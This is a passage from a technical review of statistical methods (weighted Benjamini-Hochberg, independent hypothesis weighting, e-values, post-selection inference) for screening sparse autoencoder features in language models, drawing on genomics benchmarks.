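Testing each feature at all six positions and keeping only the p-value from the position with the strongest effect makes that p-value invalid. For a null feature with six independent p-values, the smallest is below 0.05 with a probability of 26 per cent. At very small thresholds the error rate is almost six times too high, and no choice of weights can correct an invalid p-value. The researcher could make the p-value valid by taking the largest score over the six positions and recomputing that maximum in every shuffle. Even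 then, the position with the largest score should not set the weight. If scores vary more at one position than at the others, the largest null scores will tend to come from there, so that position will be associated with small p-values even among null features.

Choosing the position without using the labels is safer. The researcher could test each feature at the position where its average activation over all prompts is highest. Shuffling the labels does not change this position, so the researcher can also use it to set the feature's weight in a permutation test.

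Layer and position weights can be combined, as long as the combined weights average one. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Complex Multi-Way Classified Hypotheses* (2021) covers hypotheses that belong to several classifications at once and bounds the FDR of weighted BH under PRDS. The products of layer and position weights may not average one even when each set does, so the average needs to be checked. Suppose layer A has four tests at the final token and one elsewhere, while layer B has one at the final token and four elsewhere. With layer weights of 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and position weights of 1.5 for the final token and 0.5 elsewhere, the products average 1.24. Without rescaling, the bound on the FDR would be 1.24q.

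### Magnitude measured on which prompts?

A researcher looking for features linked to failure might well favour those that are highly active on failures, which breaks the condition. With 61 failures and 239 successes, and activations that vary equally in both groups, the mean on failures has a correlation of 0.89 with the difference in means that the test uses. If all null features have normally distributed activations with the same true mean, and the researcher keeps the 10 per cent with the highest mean on failures, about 42 per cent of those kept have one-sided p-values below 0.05. Real features differ widely in how strongly they fire, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

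Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) found this problem in genetics, in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*. Some researchers kept a gene only if its average activity was high enough in at least one of the groups they wanted to compare. This filter keeps genes that are active in one group and silent in the other, which are interesting, but among genes with no true difference between the groups, it keeps too many with extreme test statistics.

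Magnitude is a valid covariate if the researcher measures it over all prompts, ignoring the labels, and uses a permutation test. The argument has three steps:

1. Take a null feature's 300 activations as given. Its mean, variance and number of non-zero values are now fixed, and shuffling the labels changes none of them.
2. Because the feature has no link to the behaviour, every way of assigning the 61 failure labels to these activations is equally likely. The permutation p-value is therefore at most t with a probability of at most t.
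3. This holds for every possible set of activations, so it holds at every magnitude. Knowing a null feature's magnitude does not make a small p-value more likely than t.

Ignatiadis and Huber note that any covariate is allowed if the p-values are computed conditionally on it. A permutation test does this for magnitude computed without the labels, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the magnitude. This is also true if the researcher shuffles labels only among texts of similar length. Carlson's concern that nobody understands what an activation's size means affects how much power the weights add, but not whether they are valid.

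Bourgon and colleagues show that the overall mean and variance are independent of the t-statistic when the data are normal. SAE activations are mostly zeros, so an ordinary t-test does not guarantee this independence. Weighting features by how often they fire could favour the features for which the t-test fails.

### When a label-blind covariate still fails

The permutation argument applies to one null feature at a time. It does not cover weights that depend freely on the activations of other features, because some of those features may have real links to the behaviour, and their activations would then reveal the labels.

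Bourgon and colleagues give an extreme example in which a researcher ignores the labels, sorts the samples into two clusters by their overall pattern of gene activity, and keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If some genes have strong links to the disease, the clusters will nearly match the true groups, so the filter will use almost the same statistic as the test. A feature screen would have the same problem if a researcher gave more weight to features that follow the main pattern of variation across prompts, because in a set of honest and deceptive prompts that pattern might well be deception.

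The safe rule is to calculate each feature's weight only from that feature's own activations. Rescaling the weights to average one makes each weight depend on the other features too, but with thousands of features the average barely changes from one sample to the next. A researcher could avoid this dependence by fixing the formula and its scale on unrelated text, and lowering the scale slightly so that the average stays below one.

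Filtering can also change how the remaining p-values depend on each other. Bourgon and colleagues note that p-values could satisfy PRDS before filtering but not after. They did not find this to be a serious problem with gene data, but nobody seems to have checked whether it is one for SAE features, where strongly firing features may overlap more than weak ones.

### What independent filtering can gain

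Bourgon and colleagues call their approach independent filtering, because the filter and the test are independent for null variables. They tested it on 12,625 genes in 79 leukaemia patients from two genetic groups. Dropping the genes with the lowest overall variance raised the number of discoveries by up to 50 per cent. Dropping half of the genes at random roughly halved the number, so the gain came from which genes were dropped and not just from having fewer tests. Overall mean was a much worse filter. Dropping more than a quarter of the genes by their mean led to fewer discoveries than using no filter.

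Variance is informative because a real difference between two groups adds to a variable's total variance. For SAE features this addition may be small. With 61 failures and 239 successes, a difference of one standard deviation between the groups raises the total variance by only 16 per cent. The variances of features in one dictionary may differ far more than that for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, so ranking features by variance would mostly sort them by how often and how strongly they fire.

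The number of prompts on which a feature fires may be more useful. In the earlier screen that scored features only as firing or not firing, a lone discovery had to fire on at least eight of the 300 prompts. Features that fire on seven or fewer still count as tests, which lowers the threshold for the others. If they make up half of the dictionary, dropping them doubles the threshold for every remaining feature, and none of the dropped features could have been a lone discovery even at the doubled threshold. Some of them could have made it onto a longer list, where the thresholds are looser, so a researcher who expects many discoveries may lose some by dropping these features.

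Filtering can make some tests unreliable. Some genetic software improves its t-statistics by estimating how variances are distributed across all genes. Bourgon and colleagues found that after a variance filter removes the genes with the lowest variances, the software fits the distribution badly and gives too many small p-values for null genes. Any feature test that uses variance information from other features would have the same weakness.

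### Independent hypothesis weighting, step by step

All of the weights so far come from a rule that the researcher has to guess. Independent hypothesis weighting (IHW), the method Ignatiadis and Huber developed, learns the rule from the p-values and uses a form of data splitting to keep it honest. It has four steps:

1. Divide the hypotheses into groups called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. From the p-values and covariates in the other folds, learn a function that gives a weight for each value of the covariate.
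3. Apply the function to the covariates in the fold that was set aside, and rescale the weights so that they average one within that fold.
4. Repeat for every fold, then run a weighted procedure on all of the p-values together.

Ignatiadis and Huber call this cross-weighting. Their software learns the function by dividing the covariate into bins and estimating the distribution of p-values in each. It then looks for the cutoffs, one for each bin, that would give the most discoveries while keeping the estimated share of false ones below the target. It penalizes large differences between bins and sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. If the covariate is uninformative, the weights usually end up close to one.

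The guarantee depends on the final weighted procedure. The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Yekutieli forms require the folds to be independent of each other but allow any dependence between hypotheses within a fold. In the proof for Bonferroni, a null feature's p-value is independent of its weight Wᵢ, because the weight comes from the other folds and from covariates that are independent of the p-value. The probability of selecting the feature is therefore at most q·E[Wᵢ]/m. Summing over the null features gives a family-wise error rate of at most q.

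The BH form needs more than independence between each p-value and its own weight. Ignatiadis and Huber give an example with four independent null p-values that meets this condition but has an FDR above q. The weights for features 1 and 2 depend on the p-value of feature 3, and the weights for features 3 and 4 depend on the p-value of feature 1. If p₁ and p₃ are both between q/2 and q, all the weight goes to features 1 and 3, and BH selects both. At q = 0.10, the FDR is 0.102.

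This excess is tiny, but it rules out a general proof. Ignatiadis and Huber restore the guarantee by preventing the exact size of a small p-value from influencing any weight. They choose a cutoff τ, replace every p-value up to τ with zero while learning the weights, and let the procedure select only features with p-values up to τ. This version still requires the null p-values to be independent of each other and of the p-values of linked features.

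### Why layers cannot serve as folds

In genetics, chromosomes can serve as natural folds. Ignatiadis and Huber looked for links between genetic variants and the activity of genome regions on the same chromosome, with the distance between them as the covariate. They used chromosomes 1 and 2 as folds, which they consider close enough to independent, and derived the weights for each chromosome from the other. The weighted Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure made more than twice as many discoveries as the unweighted one.

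Every layer of a language model processes the same prompts, so layers are a poor analogue of chromosomes. Much of what is in the residual stream at layer 12 is still there at layer 13, and a feature at one layer can have a near-copy at the next that fires on almost the same prompts.

Suppose some null features at layer 12 happen to fire more often on failures in this sample, giving them small p-values, and all of them have high label-blind magnitudes. If IHW learns weights from layer 12, it will favour high magnitudes at layer 13. The near-copies of these features at layer 13 also have high magnitudes, and their p-values are small because of the same sample, so one chance pattern both raises their weights and lowers their p-values. Positions cannot serve as folds either, because attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Random folds are worse, since they can put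 near-copies from a single layer in different folds.

Using layers as folds also removes the effect of weighting if layer is the covariate. Every feature in a fold would have the same covariate value, so rescaling the weights to average one within the fold would set them all to exactly one, and IHW would return the unweighted list. Folds made of several layers avoid this, but IHW would have to estimate the weight for layer 12 from other layers.

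Ignatiadis and Huber suggest that researchers who cannot find independent folds deal with the dependence before testing, for example by grouping strongly correlated variables and testing each group once. For SAE features, a researcher could group near-copies by their activations on unrelated text and test the average activation of each group. The 500 near-copies in the earlier example would then count as one discovery at most. Grouping does not make layers independent, though, because less similar features still respond to the same prompts.

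Roeder and Wasserman propose another way to learn weights from the tested data without folds. They divide the tests into groups of at least 20 to 30, estimate from each group's average and variance how many real links it has and how strong they are, and calculate one weight per group. A single test has little effect on its own group's weight, so the error rate should stay close to its target. A layer with 16,384 features is far larger than the minimum, but this reasoning depends on chance errors within a group mostly cancelling out. If thousands of features in a layer respond to the same quirk of the sample, such as prompt length, they can shift the layer's average together.

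### Weights from earlier studies or separate prompts

The simplest fix is to take the weights from an earlier study. Genovese and colleagues' proof then applies directly, because no weights are learned from the data being tested. Ignatiadis and Huber consider this approach most useful when a researcher expects few discoveries, because there may be too little signal to learn weights from the data. Roeder and Wasserman describe a study of human height, with 116,204 variants and 923 participants, in which the weights came from a part of the data independent of the tests, and which made one discovery with weights and none without them.

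For a feature screen, the earlier study must have used different prompts. Researchers often reuse public benchmarks. If two studies share prompts, a layer that looked promising by chance in one will look promising again in the other. Different templates would be better still, since two samples from one template can contain the same unusual object.

If no earlier study exists, a researcher can learn the weights on one set of prompts and test on another. Roeder and Wasserman report that splitting the data this way is no better than running an unweighted test on all of it. Testing on fewer prompts lowers a feature's expected score, which grows with the square root of the number of prompts. The feature in the earlier example had a 50 per cent chance of being a lone discovery among 36 layers. If half of the prompts go towards learning weights, its chance falls to 17 per cent, even if the researcher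 puts all of the weight on two layers and the feature is in one of them.

A small pilot does better. If the researcher uses a tenth of the prompts for it and gives two layers ten times the weight of the others, the chance is 54 per cent for a feature in those two layers and 37 per cent for one elsewhere. The gain over 50 per cent is small and depends on the pilot finding the right layers. A tenth of 300 prompts would contain only about six failures. A pilot makes more sense if it uses prompts that are unsuitable for the main test, such as examples of a related behaviour.

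Separate prompts also do not change the dependence between tests. Oh (2026), in *Certifying a Sufficient Gaussian Dependence Regime for Learned Weighted FDR Control*, treats this dependence as a distinct problem and proposes a check for it. The check uses separate data to test whether the correlations between scores are positive, which is enough for PRDS when the tests are one-sided and normal. If the check passes, the researcher runs weighted BH. Otherwise, the researcher uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, with or without weights, at a slightly reduced level.

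A feature screen would almost certainly fail this check. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and the signs of their correlations are unknown. With 300 reference observations and the chance of wrongly passing limited to 1 per cent, every estimated correlation would have to be at least 0.28 for the screen to pass. Most pairs of sparse features rarely fire together, so their correlations will be close to zero or slightly negative. Oh proves that any check that limits wrong passes in this way will rarely pass when the tests are independent, so the difficulty is not specific to this design.

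### Weighted e-values

E-values allow weighting without any condition on the dependence between features. *A General Framework for Multiple Testing via E-value Aggregation and Data-Dependent Weighting* (2023) builds on the fact that e-BH only requires the expected e-values of the null features to add up to at most m. If a researcher multiplies each e-value by a fixed weight, and the weights average one, the expected total for the null features is at most the sum of their weights, which is at most m.

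The all-or-nothing conversion described earlier has a weighted form that works directly with p-values. The researcher chooses a minimum list length L in advance and sets c = Lq/m. A feature passes if its p-value is at most wᵢc. The procedure returns all passing features if there are at least L of them, and none otherwise. Passing features again get an e-value of 1/c. A null feature passes with probability at most wᵢc, so its expected e-value is at most wᵢ, and the expected total over null features is at most m.

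In the ten-feature example with q = 0.10 and a minimum of four, c is 0.04. With weights of 1.8 and 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.072 in layer A and 0.008 in layer B. Four features pass, all from A, the same list that weighted BH gives. With a minimum of five, the cutoffs rise to 0.09 and 0.01, but still only four features pass, so the procedure returns nothing.

This rule needs each null p-value to be valid given its own weight, and the weights to average at most one. The p-values can depend on each other and on other features' weights in any way, so the rule remains valid in Ignatiadis and Huber's example with four features. Layer weights fixed in advance meet these requirements, and so do label-blind magnitude weights with a permutation test. Weights that IHW learns from neighbouring layers do not, because a null feature's p-value may be related to the p-values used to set its weight.

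A researcher with a pilot study can also use e-values as the weights. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) defines ep-BH, which divides each feature's p-value by its e-value and then applies BH. If a feature has an e-value of 20 from the pilot and a p-value of 0.001 from the main study, BH uses 0.00005. The weights do not have to average one, so a large weight for one feature does not require smaller weights for the others. The limit on the false discovery rate still holds because a null feature's e-value has an expected value of at most one.

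*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that ep-BH limits the FDR if the p-values satisfy PRDS and are independent of the e-values. Computing the two from separate prompts makes them independent, but PRDS is again doubtful for SAE features. Replacing wᵢ with the pilot e-values in the all-or-nothing rule removes the need for PRDS, because a null feature then passes with probability at most c on average. This design uses the pilot data as evidence about each feature, which recovers some of the power lost by splitting the prompts.

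Weights also change how many shuffles a permutation test needs. A feature with a weight of 0.2 must reach a p-value five times smaller than an unweighted feature, which takes five times as many shuffles. A feature with a weight of 6.7 needs less than a sixth as many as an unweighted feature. If the researcher bases the number of shuffles on the unweighted threshold, features with low weights may be unable to pass, however strong their links to the behaviour are.

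## What stays valid when the list is narrowed after the search

A researcher can use a covariate such as layer to set weights before the search or to pick features from the resulting list. The false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee covers the whole list that a weighted search returns, but not a subset that the researcher picks from it.

Suppose BH with q = 0.10 selects 100 features, of which 10 are null. Ten of the 100 are in the first layer, and seven of those are null, perhaps because they all respond to the same quirk of the prompts. The full list meets the 10 per cent target, but a paper that reported only the first-layer features would have a list that is 70 per cent false.

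### Why a shorter list loses the guarantee

Control of the family-wise error rate still holds after the list is narrowed. If a list contains no false discoveries, neither does any part of it, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi could drop any of the 146 features that passed their Holm correction without losing that control. The FDR is the expected share of discoveries that are false, and dropping real discoveries raises that share. In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2011) consider the FDR poorly suited to exploratory work, in which researchers choose what to follow up after seeing the results.

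Even keeping only the strongest features can break the guarantee. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* points out that this happens if a researcher runs BH, looks at the data and then decides how many of the smallest p-values to report. Closed BH, the improved version of BH, sometimes lets the researcher swap a selected feature for another with a similar p-value, but the list has to stay the same length. Goeman calls this extra freedom "essentially negligible".

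Adjusted p-values can hide the problem. A feature's adjusted p-value is the lowest q at which BH would select it. In the earlier ten-feature example, the layer B feature with a p-value of 0.019 has an adjusted p-value of 0.063. As Goeman stresses, this number describes the feature together with the list it belongs to. It does not mean that the feature has a 6.3 per cent chance of being null.

### Testing each layer separately

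A researcher who wants a list for each layer can run BH once per layer. In the ten-feature example with q = 0.10, this selects four features from layer A and one from layer B, compared with three and one in the pooled search.

Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, shows how much pooling can distort the results for each group. The data were brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children, with a test at each of 15,443 locations. A pooled search at q = 0.10 selected 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate searches selected 281 in the front half and none in the back. The many strong results at the front made the pooled cutoff looser than the back's separate cutoff, and including the back made it stricter than the front's.

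Efron argues that separate searches usually keep the FDR of the combined list near q as well, because a rate does not grow with the number of tests. This can fail when some groups are expected to produce very few discoveries, as is likely for many layers in a feature screen. Suppose one layer out of 36 has 20 strongly linked features, the other layers have none, and all tests are independent. Running BH at q = 0.05 in every layer then produces, on average, about two false discoveries from the 35 layers without links and about one from the layer with links, so about 13 per cent of the combined list is false.

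Separate testing also does not help if a whole layer's scores are shifted. In the brain data, nearly all scores in one band of locations were unusually high, because of either the scanner or a broad difference between the groups. When Efron compared the 1,956 locations in that band with the band's own typical spread of scores, none stood out. If most features in a layer respond slightly to prompt length, the highest scores in that layer may not stand out from the layer's other scores either.

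### Choosing layers first and testing within them

Researchers often look for promising layers and report features only from those. No procedure can guarantee a low FDR within every layer chosen this way. If researchers report a layer whenever BH finds something in it, every feature they report from a layer with no real links is a false discovery.

Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, aim instead to limit the average false discovery proportion (FDP) over the chosen groups. A researcher who chooses R of M layers runs BH in each chosen layer at level Rq/M. The level is adjusted because all the errors could fall in the chosen layers. Testing at level q would then make the average over those layers M/R times too high, and multiplying the level by R/M cancels this out.

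With three of 36 layers selected and q = 0.05, the level within each layer is 0.0042. In the ten-feature example, suppose the researcher tests only layers whose smallest p-value is below 0.01. Only layer A qualifies, so the level falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and BH selects two features instead of the four it would have selected if the researcher had chosen layer A in advance.

The FDP averaged over layers can differ a lot from the FDP of the combined list. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 groups, where 36 have one discovery each, all real, and the other four have ten each, half of them false. The average FDP is 5 per cent, but 26 per cent of all the discoveries are false. In another of their examples, the average is 25 per cent and the combined figure is 5 per cent. The average is the better measure if a paper discusses each layer in turn, and the combined figure is better if it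 presents one list.

The proof requires either independent groups or p-values that all satisfy positive regression dependence (PRDS). Neither is likely to hold for SAE features, so this method reduces the selection problem but gives no firm guarantee.

### Filters fixed in advance

Researchers also drop features whose descriptions make no sense. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, build this step into the search. Their method, Focused BH, takes a filter that the researcher specified beforehand. For each cutoff t, it estimates the false share as

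m × t / (number of features left after filtering)

Focused BH then uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate is at most q. Ordinary BH divides by the number of features before filtering, so the Focused BH cutoff is never looser than the ordinary one.

Suppose BH selects 100 of 16,384 features at q = 0.05, with a cutoff of 0.0003, and only 40 have sensible descriptions. The estimated false discovery rate for those 40 is 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. Reporting all 40 at q = 0.05 would require a cutoff of 0.00012, so any with larger p-values drop out. Removing features can only lower the cutoff, so someone needs to read only the 100 selected descriptions. That person should not see the p-values and should judge the descriptions by a rule that does not depend on them.

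The guarantee holds under PRDS if the filter is monotonic, meaning that smaller p-values and a longer starting list never shorten the filtered list. A filter that keeps or drops each feature based on a fixed judgement of its description meets this condition. If the p-values are independent, the guarantee holds for a wider range of filters. Katsevich and colleagues also provide a more conservative version for any filter and any dependence between p-values, which is safer for SAE features.

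### Copies of one feature in adjacent layers

Focused BH is also useful when several features represent the same thing. Each copy that BH selects raises the rank of the features after it, which loosens their threshold. A researcher could exploit this by adding features already known to be linked to the behaviour.

Suppose a search covers 589,824 features in 36 layers at q = 0.05. Ten ideas are strongly linked to the behaviour, and each appears as a separate feature in ten layers. If BH selects all 100 of these copies and the tests are independent, it also selects about five null features on average, which is about 5 per cent of the list. If the researcher then merges the copies of each idea, the list has ten real findings and about five false ones, so about a third of the findings are false. Without the extra copies, BH would have selected about half a null feature on average.

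To prevent this, the researcher can group near-copies as described earlier and use a filter that keeps one feature per group. Focused BH then divides by the number of groups instead of the number of copies. This filter is monotonic if the groups are fixed. It may not be monotonic if the researcher groups only the selected features by linking any two that are similar, because adding one feature that resembles two others can merge them into a single group and shorten the list.

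Testing each group's average activation also solves the problem. However, Katsevich and colleagues note that the best member of a group is hard to choose before seeing the data. For example, a feature might be linked to the behaviour most clearly at layer 14, and averaging it with weaker copies would dilute the link.

### Bounds that allow any choice afterwards

Goeman and Solari reverse the usual roles by letting the researcher choose any list and having the procedure return an upper limit on how many features in it are null. The limits hold for all possible lists at once with, say, 95 per cent probability, so the researcher can revise the list as often as desired (*Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, 2016).

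The method, called closed testing, takes every set of features and tests the hypothesis that all of them are null. It rejects a set only if the tests reject that set and every set containing it. The limit on null features in a chosen list is the size of the list's largest subset that the method did not reject. With 95 per cent probability, the test does not reject the set of all null features, and then the method cannot reject any subset of it. The null features in the chosen list are one such subset, so their number cannot exceed the limit. This argument needs only that one test to be right, so it covers every list at once.

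A dictionary has far too many subsets to test one by one, but shortcuts exist. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, give a formula for lists made up of all features with p-values up to t. With 95 per cent confidence, the number of null features is at most

2.16 × (1 + m × t), rounded down

at every cutoff simultaneously. With 16,384 features and a BH list of 100 at q = 0.05, m × t is at most 5, so no more than 12 of the 100 are null. If 20 features have p-values below 0.00001, at most two of those are null.

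The formula also gives limits for other lists. Suppose six of ten selected first-layer features are among the strongest 20. At most two of those six are null, and the other four could all be null, so at most six of the ten are null. If none of the ten were among the strongest 20, the limit could be ten, meaning that every feature on the first-layer list might be null.

These bounds are stricter than FDR control. Katsevich and Ramdas applied a related bound to genetic data on platelet counts. They got 1,460 discoveries when they limited the FDR to 10 per cent, and 813 when they limited the FDP to 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For diabetes, the number fell from 50 to zero, so a screen where few linked features are expected could return no discoveries.

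The formula assumes that null p-values are independent. For SAE features, the researcher can instead fix a cutoff in advance and use the shuffle counts described earlier. The 95th percentile of those counts is a 95 per cent upper limit on the number of null features below the cutoff in the real data, provided the null features as a group are unrelated to the labels. If the limit is 12, any 30 features picked from the list include at least 18 real ones, with 95 per cent confidence. *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (2018) uses closed testing to tighten such bounds.

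Some procedures also let the researcher choose after the search and still control the FDR. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* improves the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure so that it returns a collection of lists, any of which the researcher may report. The improved procedure works under any dependence but has less power than BH. On the set of 7,128 genes mentioned earlier, it made 648 discoveries at q = 0.05, about half as many as BH.

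The all-or-nothing rule from the earlier sections allows a similar choice. If the minimum list length is L, the cutoff is Lq/m, and on average at most Lq null features pass. Any list of at least L passing features therefore has an average FDP of at most q, no matter how the researcher picks it. With a minimum of 100 and 250 passing features, the researcher can discard up to 150 for any reason. Keeping the option to report only ten features requires a minimum of ten, which makes the cutoff ten times stricter than a minimum of 100 does.

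### Trying several covariates

Choosing between finished lists can break false discovery control, just as choosing within one can. Suppose a researcher weights the search by layer, then by position, then by activation magnitude, and reports the longest list. The chances of a false list add up across the three searches, as they do across layers when only the layer with the longest list is reported. If no features are linked to the behaviour and each search uses q = 0.05, the chance of reporting a false list is at most 15 per cent, and it will be lower than that because the searches share p-values. Running BH at several values of q and choosing one afterwards is the same kind of mistake, as Katsevich and Ramdas warn.

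Searching in many places makes a chance finding more likely, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a search that scanned 5,036 distributions of particle data for unexpected bumps. To judge the largest bump, physicists simulate data without any new particle and repeat the entire search on it. A feature screen could do the same by shuffling the labels and rerunning every step, including the choice of covariate. The result shows how often the search would find something if no feature were linked to the behaviour, but not which features in the real list have no link.

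Two simpler fixes keep the FDR guarantee. The researcher can run each of the three searches at q/3. The FDP of the chosen list cannot exceed the sum of the three FDPs, and the expected value of that sum is at most q. Alternatively, the researcher can average each feature's three weights and run one search at the full q. If each set of weights averages one, so do the combined weights, and there is only one list, so the researcher does not have to choose. A researcher who has already compared several covariates should report all of them. Grosso and colleagues ask for the same openness, because a reader cannot judge a correction without knowing how broad the search was.

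### Inflated effect sizes

A feature with a real link to the behaviour can have an exaggerated effect in the data used to select it. Suppose a feature has an expected score of 4 but needs 5.23 to be the only discovery among 589,824 tests. It passes in 11 per cent of studies, and its average score in those studies is 5.7. With 61 failures and 239 successes, a true difference of 0.57 standard deviations would appear as 0.82 on average. Features with very strong links pass nearly every time, so their estimates are almost unbiased.

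Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for how a candidate was selected. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated studies that report a 90 per cent interval for whichever candidate scored highest. The interval contained the true value in under 1 per cent of simulations with no real effects and in 89 per cent of those with strong effects.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a correction in 2005 that widens every reported interval to keep the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, at or below a chosen limit q. If R of m features pass the screen, they build each interval at confidence level 1 − Rq/m. For 100 of 16,384 features at q = 0.05, the intervals are about 1.8 times as wide as ordinary 95 per cent intervals.

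This limits the error on average over all selections, but the intervals can still be too narrow when the wrong candidate is selected. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, only one candidate had a real effect. The 90 per cent Bonferroni intervals contained the true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent when the wrong candidate was selected. They therefore prefer intervals that account for which candidate was selected.

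Such intervals can be very wide. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, shorten them by adding a little randomness to the selection, so that higher-scoring candidates are likely but not certain to be selected. The researcher knows the selection probabilities, and so can correct for them exactly when the scores are normally distributed. In one example, an older method's intervals were about six times as long. The new method requires choosing the number of selected candidates in advance, so it suits a screen that keeps the top 20 features better than one that uses BH.

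Correcting an estimate for selection is not always worthwhile. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared methods for experiments with two or more treatments. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates. It picks the winner in one part of the data and measures it in another, then swaps the parts. When one treatment was much better, the uncorrected estimate did best. Most feature screens are probably closer to the case with similar treatments, because many candidates have scores near the cutoff.

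### Confirmation on new prompts

Testing the chosen features on new prompts solves most of these problems. The researcher can narrow the first list in any way, including by reading descriptions or favouring a layer, and then run BH on the remaining features with the new data. The guarantee applies to the features that BH selects in this second test. With 100 features left and q = 0.05, a single discovery needs a p-value of 0.0005 or lower, which takes about 2,000 shuffles instead of 328,000.

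Splitting existing prompts leaves fewer for the first search and so weakens it, as does setting aside data to learn weights. Bakshi and colleagues found that splitting gave valid intervals but picked noticeably worse winners. Interpretability researchers can often avoid this by writing new prompts for the second test. The new data also give unbiased effect sizes, as long as the researcher reports every feature that entered the second test. Reporting only those that passed brings back some of the inflation. The second test confirms only that a feature is associated with the behaviour, whereas ablation on held-out prompts tests whether removing the feature changes the behaviour.

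Shared templates undermine this check, as they do when weights come from an earlier study. A random split of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts would put about half of the 45 prompts containing "the keys" in each half, so a feature that fires on "keys" would pass in both. Keeping all prompts with the same object in the same half would prevent this. The same applies to sets of deceptive prompts that reuse a scenario with different names.

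The SAE can also carry information between the two sides. If its training text included the test prompts, some features may have formed around phrases common in those prompts and rare elsewhere. A permutation test remains valid if the behaviour labels played no part in training, because shuffling the labels does not change the features, but the effect sizes may be larger than on text the SAE has never seen. The p-values can also be invalid if the labels influenced the training, or if the researcher used the test prompts to choose between several SAEs.

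This problem is worse when the labels come from the activations, for example when a researcher clusters prompts by their features and then tests which features differ between clusters. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a similar analysis of gene activity. When the data had no real groups, 90 per cent intervals for the difference between clusters contained the true value only 37 per cent of the time. Splitting the prompts does not help if the clustering used both halves.

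## Simulations and genomic benchmarks of weighted screening

The proofs limit the false discoveries in a weighted search, but they do not show how many real links the weights add. Geneticists have measured this in simulations, where they know which effects are real, and in large data sets with well-understood covariates. Good covariates usually add a modest number of discoveries, and poor ones lose few. However, in most of these studies, a far larger share of the tested effects were real than is likely in a feature screen.

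### Gains from an informative covariate

Ignatiadis and Huber, in the study described earlier, report one of the largest gains: weights based on the distance between a genetic variant and a region of the same chromosome more than doubled the number of discoveries. The data came from 75 people and gave about 16 billion pairs to test. Neighbouring variants are strongly correlated, so they used the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure at q = 0.01, which with this many tests is the same as running BH at about q = 0.0004. The learned weights were high at short distances and fell to zero for the most distant pairs.

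A feature screen also has many tests with strong dependence between them, but layer is unlikely to be as good a covariate as distance. Biologists already expected variants to affect mainly nearby regions, and the p-values for distant pairs looked almost entirely null. Layers are far less independent than chromosomes.

Gains are usually smaller. Korthauer, Kimes and colleagues (2019) compared BH and one of its older variants with six newer methods, including IHW, in *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*. In one experiment, they started from 48 yeast samples grown under the same condition, with readings for 6,553 genes. They drew two random groups of five or ten samples and changed the readings of 500 or 2,000 genes in one group. They therefore knew which genes really differed, while the data kept their natural noise and correlations. As the covariate,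 they used the weight they had given each gene when choosing which to change, and they added noise to it to make a weaker version. They repeated each setting 100 times, and also ran simulations with artificial test statistics.

IHW kept the FDR within its target in almost all simulation settings, as did AdaPT, which learns a p-value cutoff that varies with the covariate, and a method that scales BH's adjusted p-values by an estimate of how common null hypotheses are at each covariate value. FDRreg and ASH failed to do so in more than 40 per cent of the settings. They were among the most powerful methods, but they rely on nearly normal test statistics and produced too many false discoveries when the statistics had heavier tails. Very sparse features would probably cause the same problem.

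Korthauer and colleagues describe the gain in power from a covariate as modest. The gain grew with the number of tests, the quality of the covariate and the share of real effects. IHW had a visible advantage over BH only with at least several thousand tests, which one SAE layer easily provides. The share of real effects is less comparable, because most of the simulations made 10 per cent of null hypotheses false, which would mean about 1,600 linked features in a dictionary of 16,384.

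A search can also use many covariates. Zhou, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Covariate Adaptive Family-wise Error Rate Control for Genome-Wide Association Studies*, used 75 covariates for each variant in a search of 9 million variants for links to 27 traits. Their method found more locations in the genome than its competitors for 21 of the traits. A similar model could combine layer, position and magnitude without a researcher choosing the weights by hand. The proof for their method assumes independent tests, although the method also performed well in simulations with correlated tests.

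### The cost of a poor covariate

When Korthauer and colleagues replaced the covariate with random numbers, most methods still found about as many real effects as the older ones. IHW had lower power than BH in about 10 per cent of the simulation settings, usually by a small amount. AdaPT was less reliable because it could fit noise. It made fewer discoveries than the older methods in about a quarter of the real data sets. Letting it choose a model that ignores the covariate improved its performance in the simulation where they tried this.

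In *Improving Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies with Weighted False Discovery Rate Control*, Lin and Lee (2012) tested fixed weights under conditions closer to those of a feature screen. Each of their 15,000 simulated studies had 500 patients, 500 healthy people and 314,174 variants with realistic correlations. Only six variants affected the disease. Lin and Lee gave variants in selected regions two, five or ten times the weight of the others, and weighted BH kept the FDR below 5 per cent in every scenario. Weighting reduced power very little when none of the favoured regions contained a disease variant.

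Lin and Lee also ran BH separately on the favoured variants and on the rest. This found more disease variants than weighting when the favoured regions were right, but when they were wrong, the FDR of the combined list reached 5.6 per cent. That is only slightly above the target with two groups, but the excess could be much larger with 36 layers, as the earlier example of separate searches by layer showed.

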